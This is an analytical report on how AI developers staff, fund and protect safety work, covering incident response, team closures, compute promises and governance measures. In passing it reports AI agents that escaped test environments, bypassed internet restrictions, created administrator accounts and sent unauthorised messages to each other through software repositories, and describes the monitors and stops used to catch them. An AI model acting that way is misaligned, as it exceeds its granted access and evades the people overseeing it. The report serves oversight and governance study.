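Extra staff help little if nobody knows who is allowed to act. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident explains that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. Recognising it may require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour). They work in different teams, so a warning that seems minor to one team may never reach another that would understand it.

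OpenAI plans to centralise its response by adding rules for misaligned models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

| Part of the plan | What it will settle |
|---|---|
| Severity levels | Which behaviours staff must escalate, such as agents coordinating without permission |
| Escalation | How a warning from a monitor or an employee reaches the right people |
| Ownership | Which teams must take part in each response |
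| Decision rights | Who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart |

OpenAI is also building software to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to find every model in the family responsible for the breach, so the software could save more time than adding people to search by hand.

Rules like these would have addressed the main failure in June, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue after it triggered an alert. They might also have helped after the first sighting in May, because OpenAI now plans to include unauthorised messages between agents in its severity levels.

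In the September incident, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. That is five times OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a critical alert. The company was still putting its new process in place, and stopping within hours was much better than letting the evaluation continue, as it had in June. Because detection had taken only minutes, a larger monitoring team would have done little to shorten the delay. A clear instruction to stop the run by hand whenever the automatic stop fails could have prevented most of it.

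### Preparing borrowed staff

Responders also need access to the systems they must fix. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. Someone reassigned from a product team that morning might have spent those hours waiting for permission to log in.

Better security makes it harder to move people to safety work during an incident. Anthropic's spring effort reduced the number of people with standing access to sensitive systems, and OpenAI is making similar changes. Both are right to do this, since an attacker could steal any account with access to model weights. A company can prepare emergency access for named people and leave it switched off until an incident leader approves it. It also has to test the arrangement occasionally, record everything those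 people do, and remove their access when they return to their usual jobs.

A rehearsal would test the access and the written instructions together. In an exercise based on the September incident, organisers could disable the automatic stop without warning the responders and time how long the responders took to stop the run. If each of 40 reserves spent three days a year on exercises, the company would use 24 person-weeks. In the earlier example, preparation that cut learning time from four weeks to one added 40 person-weeks of work during a two-week emergency and 120 during a six-week one. Three days of exercises probably wouldn't cut learning time by that much. With one emergency a year, the exercises would make up for the time they took if they achieved 60% of that gain in a two-week emergency, or 20% in a six-week one.

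Permanent staff have to plan the exercises, keep the instructions current and decide what borrowed staff should do. Anthropic's security team did this in the spring, and the quality and monitoring teams had a similar role during the freeze. Borrowed staff usually rely on the permanent staff to tell them where the risks are. When the plan left out evaluations, the 150 extra engineers did a lot of work but did not close that gap. A permanent team should therefore ask some borrowed staff to look for work that the plan has missed, especially if they come from teams that run unusual systems.

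The permanent team also takes over whatever the borrowed staff build. OpenAI's technical report warns that production systems change rapidly and that engineers often introduce security gaps by accident. Blocking outgoing traffic on a cluster, for example, protects it only until somebody adds an exception without understanding the risk. If nobody has time to check for such changes after the borrowed engineers leave, the company will gradually lose what it gained from moving them.

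### Anthropic's second reassignment

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now joining them, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Alongside this, the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's recent actions as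 voluntary first steps toward the rules he wants for the whole industry.

It makes sense to delay the next model and move people from training to safety work at the same time. People who work on training already know the systems that need stronger safeguards, so they should learn the work faster than product engineers would. Moving them also directly slows the next model, and a planned delay reduces the pressure to send them back. In the earlier example, untrained newcomers contribute barely more work in six weeks than it takes to teach them, so the delay will achieve much more if most of the people moved need little teaching.

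Two large reassignments within eight months suggest that Anthropic's need for safety staff has grown permanently. Alternatively, each reassignment may have dealt with a separate backlog that will not return. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many of the reassigned staff stay in safety work after the new model begins training. If most of them stay, the transfers have enlarged the company's permanent safety capacity.

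AI models may also reduce the number of people a company has to move to safety work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei described that number as typical of what AI-driven searches were uncovering across the industry. If each issue took a person only an hour to check and fix, the work would occupy 100 people for six working weeks, at six productive hours a day. Models that can check and repair flaws as well as find them would therefore save far more staff time than models that only find them.

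Managers, however, can't count on having their strongest model in every emergency. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve later ones, but exempts security, alignment and safety work once it has cleared the model for internal use. OpenAI's September pause was stricter because it stopped all tool use by the company's most capable models, which can do little security work without tools. A company that relies on such a model to investigate incidents should keep an older one ready, along with people who know how to do the work without either model.

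## Which arrangement holds up under commercial pressure?

Moving people into safety work helps only as long as managers leave them there. When a company wants the safety staff's time or computing power for a product, managers may see a permanent safety team as overhead and cut or dissolve it. A team assigned to one release is harder to do without, because somebody has to test the model, but managers can overrule it if addressing its concerns would delay the launch.

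Dissolving a permanent team does more lasting damage than overruling a release team once. Suppose a company launches one model a quarter for four years and overrules its release team at 10% of launches. The team's advice still counts at the other 90%. If the company has a permanent team instead, and each quarter begins with a 10% chance that managers dissolve it for good, the team will exist for an average of 46% of the 16 quarters. For that average to reach 90%, the chance of dissolution would have to be just over 1% a quarter.

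The comparison assumes that these decisions occur at random. But a company racing a rival might overrule its release team at every launch, and former members of a dissolved team might continue the same work elsewhere. OpenAI has experienced both kinds of pressure.

### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to look for ways to control future AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It closed the team in May 2024 and told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs.

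In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews. Leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

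One source told Kahn that the company never made clear how to calculate the 20%. The source suggested three possible schedules, which differ greatly in the early years.

| Possible meaning | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

*Shares are of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.*

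The New Yorker later found that the team got about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could still have been keeping its promise when it closed the team, because most of the compute was not yet due. Such a promise does little to protect a team, because the company can provide almost nothing for three years without breaking it.

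Even on a generous reading, OpenAI's promise would have given the team a shrinking share of the company's compute, because it covered only 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. If total compute doubled every year, that share would fall to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

Despite the four-year promise, the team had to argue for compute every quarter, and it depended heavily on one person to do so. Kahn's sources said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the team's other leader, was the only member with enough influence to succeed. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, and he never returned to work after OpenAI rehired Altman. Five sources said the team's problems with compute then got worse, while another said they had existed from the start.

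### Closures and the Preparedness dispute

OpenAI has closed at least three safety teams since 2024, and may have closed a fourth.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI closed it and reassigned the members |
| 2024 | AGI Readiness | OpenAI closed it |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI closed it and reassigned the members |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | OpenAI divided the work by subject, but denies closing the team |

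When OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, the team's leader became the company's "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). He had left OpenAI by August.

Closing a team does less harm if its members continue the work in new jobs, but many of OpenAI's safety researchers left the company. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" rather than to a coordinated protest. A company can therefore lose nearly half of a permanent group without deciding to cut it.

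OpenAI set up Preparedness in 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. Its leadership changed often. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role in 2024. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that Sandhini Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work" and had led the Safety Advisory Group for two months. A former employee told the newsletter that, even from inside the company, it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was responsible. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness and moved to a narrower job about five months later.

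The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and gave its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. The company described the change as streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeated the Financial Times account and added that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at $1 trillion.

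OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The practical questions are whether Jain can see every assessment, move testers from one subject to another, and delay a launch. OpenAI's statement answers the first question fairly well, since the leads for all three subjects report to one person, but not the other two.

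OpenAI slowed development in August, after the reorganisation, because of concern about Astra's cyber capability. This is weak evidence that the new arrangement can produce a difficult decision, because only about a week separated the reorganisation from the Astra results and OpenAI was still dealing with a very public failure. A better test would be a launch that looks profitable at a time when nothing has recently gone wrong.

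### A central team or staff in product teams

A central team's managers don't depend on a product's success, so its members can criticise the product at less risk to their careers. The team can also compare problems across the company. A central team with access to all of OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach would have had a better chance of connecting them. Having a central team also makes it clear who was responsible when a decision goes wrong.

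Safety staff inside a product team know the product better and can influence it before engineers have built the expensive parts. If they find on the first day of a project that an agent doesn't need permission to send email, removing the permission takes almost no work. If a central reviewer finds the same thing a week before launch, they have to ask for a delay. The Next Web also points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

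Microsoft uses both. Its Office of Responsible AI sets rules for the whole company, while staff in product divisions help engineers apply them. In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had eliminated a third group, Ethics and Society, which helped product designers turn the central rules into features. The group had about 30 people in 2020, before a reorganisation that year cut it to about seven.

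Microsoft kept the central office and cut people who worked closely with product teams. OpenAI did nearly the opposite, closing central research teams and giving more of the work to subject leaders. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that neither placement guarantees that a team will survive. A central office may be safer from cuts when the company can't sell something until the office completes a task, such as approving a sensitive use. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such task, because its research concerned future systems and managers could postpone it without delaying any product.

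Meta went further in moving decisions to product teams. According to internal documents that Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond described for NPR in May 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision with a list of requirements. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still decide new and complicated ones.

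These reviews concern features of apps such as Instagram more than dangerous abilities of AI models, but the incentives are similar. Automation removes a queue that might delay a launch and frees reviewers for harder cases. But it also lets the people who want to launch supply the answers that determine how much scrutiny they get. Meta could limit this problem by having central staff recheck a random sample of automatic approvals, including some that product teams rated as harmless.

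#### When the launch date wins

Which team safety staff belong to matters less if senior managers hear a concern and reject it. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, two employees emailed top executives to warn about security, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The warning had already reached people who could act on it, so moving the two employees to another team would not have helped.

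Schiffer and Newton reported similar pressure at Microsoft. An executive told the Ethics and Society group in 2020 that Microsoft's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. A member asked him to reconsider shrinking the group, and he declined.

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he wrote in the Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

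Both claims can be true. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, but a company can pause after a serious incident and still hurry its ordinary launches. Robinson saw a dozen launches from the inside, so he could tell whether the rush was unusual more easily than somebody who had worked on only one. Shortened tests are the most visible result of this pressure, but losing time between launches may matter as much, since that is when staff could build better tests.

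### What rules can protect safety work?

Companies and regulators have proposed or adopted several measures to protect safety work from commercial pressure. Most can show that safety work is short of resources, but few can correct the shortage.

| Device | What it can enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved compute | Little, unless somebody outside the team's management checks the amount | The company chooses how to count it |
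| Authority to delay a launch | A delay, until somebody more senior reverses it | The same managers may want the launch |
| European Commission's code | Questions from a regulator, and fines under the law behind it | "Appropriate" resources has no number |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Refusal to approve a deployment | The chief executive shares the final decision on risk |
| Public roadmap | An explanation when the company misses a goal | No penalty |
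| Internal audit | A report to the board that managers can't easily suppress | The board has to act on it |

#### Reserved compute

A useful promise of compute to a safety team would state what total the share is taken from, how much is due each quarter, and who outside the research leadership checks that the team receives it. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team did not clearly state any of these.

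OpenAI's monitoring requirement for training runs that involve tools works better because it is tied to an activity, so the monitoring budget grows with the training and nobody has to request more chips each quarter. To spend less, managers have to narrow the rule or train less. This arrangement looks the most likely of those here to survive commercial pressure, although OpenAI has had it for only a few months. The Next Web reported that OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Future shareholders may ask why it pays for monitoring that it doesn't charge to customers.

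The method suits routine work, such as providing a monitor for every training run, much better than research, because a company can't sensibly require a discovery each time.

#### Authority to delay

A rule that stops work at a specified level of danger still leaves room for discretion, because somebody has to decide whether a model has reached that level. After the Hugging Face breach, some safety experts thought the models responsible might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. OpenAI interprets its own policy, so outsiders could object but could not make the company stop.

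Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments and oversees resources, make the final judgement on each Risk Report. After they decide, Anthropic informs its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. The board and trust must approve the report in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

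An officer who wanted more testers could therefore refuse to approve a launch until they arrived. This power is hard to use often, especially against a chief executive who disagrees. The officer would be in a stronger position if the policy required the board to hear every disagreement about resources before the launch.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's August pause and argued that a slowdown should give a company enough time to meet a safety standard rather than last for a fixed period. A standard gives managers a reason to supply whatever the safety team lacks, because that is the fastest way to resume.

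#### The European code

The European Commission's code is voluntary, but it describes one way for companies to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI's annualised revenue recently passed $40 billion. For a company with annual revenue of that amount, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion.

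Besides promising appropriate resources, signatories have to describe how they divide responsibility for assessing and reducing the most serious risks. A company that closed a team would therefore have to explain who took over its responsibilities. The regulator could then compare the description with what staff actually do, which would be much easier than proving that 12 testers were too few and 15 would have been appropriate.

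Enforcement depends on the regulator's own staffing. The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the European Commission's AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people. They expected the strictest rules to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, which would mean roughly 7 to 20 officials per company. They also warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody at the Commission's AI Office responsible for studying what was coming next. Regulators seem to have the same difficulty as AI companies in protecting work that has no deadline.

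#### Public roadmaps and audits

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says it wants the roadmap to create pressure for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise and can conflict with immediate commercial aims. It grades its own progress, keeps old versions online and must discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports. It also says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them.

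None of these goals is a hard commitment. Still, under a similar roadmap, OpenAI would have had to report progress on its compute promise while the team existed, and readers could have seen a shortfall after a few months instead of learning about it from anonymous sources after the team closed. But a roadmap covers results, so a company can meet its goals by overworking a small team or by choosing easy ones.

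Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) for a group that reports directly to the board on whether a company's risk management works. Other industries have long had such groups. Auditors would be independent of senior management, so they could tell the board that a safety team had lost its compute or that nobody was responsible for a particular risk. Staff could also bring concerns to them. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can undermine its independence, and that its value depends on the quality of its auditors.

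At OpenAI, an auditor could have compared Superalignment's quarterly compute allocations with the public promise and reported the gap to the board within months. The board could then have asked for more compute or had the company withdraw the promise. An auditor would have been less help in judging whether the team's research deserved the promised 20%.

Anthropic has some of this in place. It regularly reviews how it carries out its policy, and about once a year an outside organisation checks whether it has followed the main procedures. The outside review doesn't assess results, so a company could pass with a properly documented assessment by an exhausted team. Anthropic also updates its board quarterly on reports that the company may have broken its policy.

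OpenAI began a different experiment in November 2026. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, discussions with staff, a way to resolve disputes and rules on publication. Outside evaluators who work on site can spot an overwhelmed monitoring team much sooner than those who receive a finished model, but they still need OpenAI's permission to be there.

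All these checks rely on staff speaking frankly. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who allege the company punished them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right.

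Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked for clear procedures for working with outsiders. Even if the dismissals were justified, unclear rules could make other staff less willing to tell an assessor that their team is short of people. Written protection helps a little. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested shares from departing staff who criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the terms.

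Staff also have some power. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. A company can overrule two people who email their concerns much more easily than several hundred who might leave for a competitor.

### Why headcount and spending figures are hard to compare

No major AI company publishes a consistent series of figures for safety staff, compute and spending. The available numbers count different things.

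| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 25 people, May 2024 | Remaining members of OpenAI's Superalignment team |
| About 30 people, falling to 16 by August 2024 | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety, from outside reporting |
| More than 400 people, end of 2023 | Microsoft staff with responsible AI duties, full-time or part-time |
| $7.5 million, February 2026 | OpenAI's grant for alignment research outside the company |
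| $1 billion over a year, from March 2026 | Planned grants from the OpenAI Foundation for many causes |
| Roughly 20% of the compute monitored, 2026 | Extra compute for OpenAI's monitoring |

Microsoft's figures show why headcount is hard to interpret. The company reported nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in early 2023, 129 of them full-time. By the end of the year it had more than 400, more than half of them full-time. The total rose by about 14%, but the number of full-time staff rose by at least 55%. Responsible AI at Microsoft also includes fairness, privacy and accessibility, so comparing its 400 people with the 16 at OpenAI would be a poor way to judge which company did more to prevent catastrophic harm.

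Grants are even less useful as a measure of internal capacity. OpenAI's $7.5 million went to the Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute that typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The grant may produce valuable research, but it doesn't pay anyone to answer an alert at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger pledge covers health research and the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health, as WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. Counting that pledge as a safety budget would make OpenAI's safety spending look far larger, even though the company would have no more testers.

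OpenAI's 20% compute figures from 2023 and 2026 measure different things. The 2023 promise was a share of all the compute secured by a certain date, while the 2026 monitoring figure is a share of the compute used by whatever the company monitors.

Outsiders could learn much more if companies published four figures every quarter: the number of full-time safety staff by type of work, safety compute as a share of the company's total, the number of requests for more staff or compute, and the number of requests managers refused. Companies have reasons to withhold some of this, since total compute is commercially sensitive and a precise account of who monitors what could help attackers. They could give auditors the exact figures and publish broad ranges. The number of refusals would be especially informative because it can reveal a shortage early. OpenAI was refusing such requests from its Superalignment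 team long before it closed the team.
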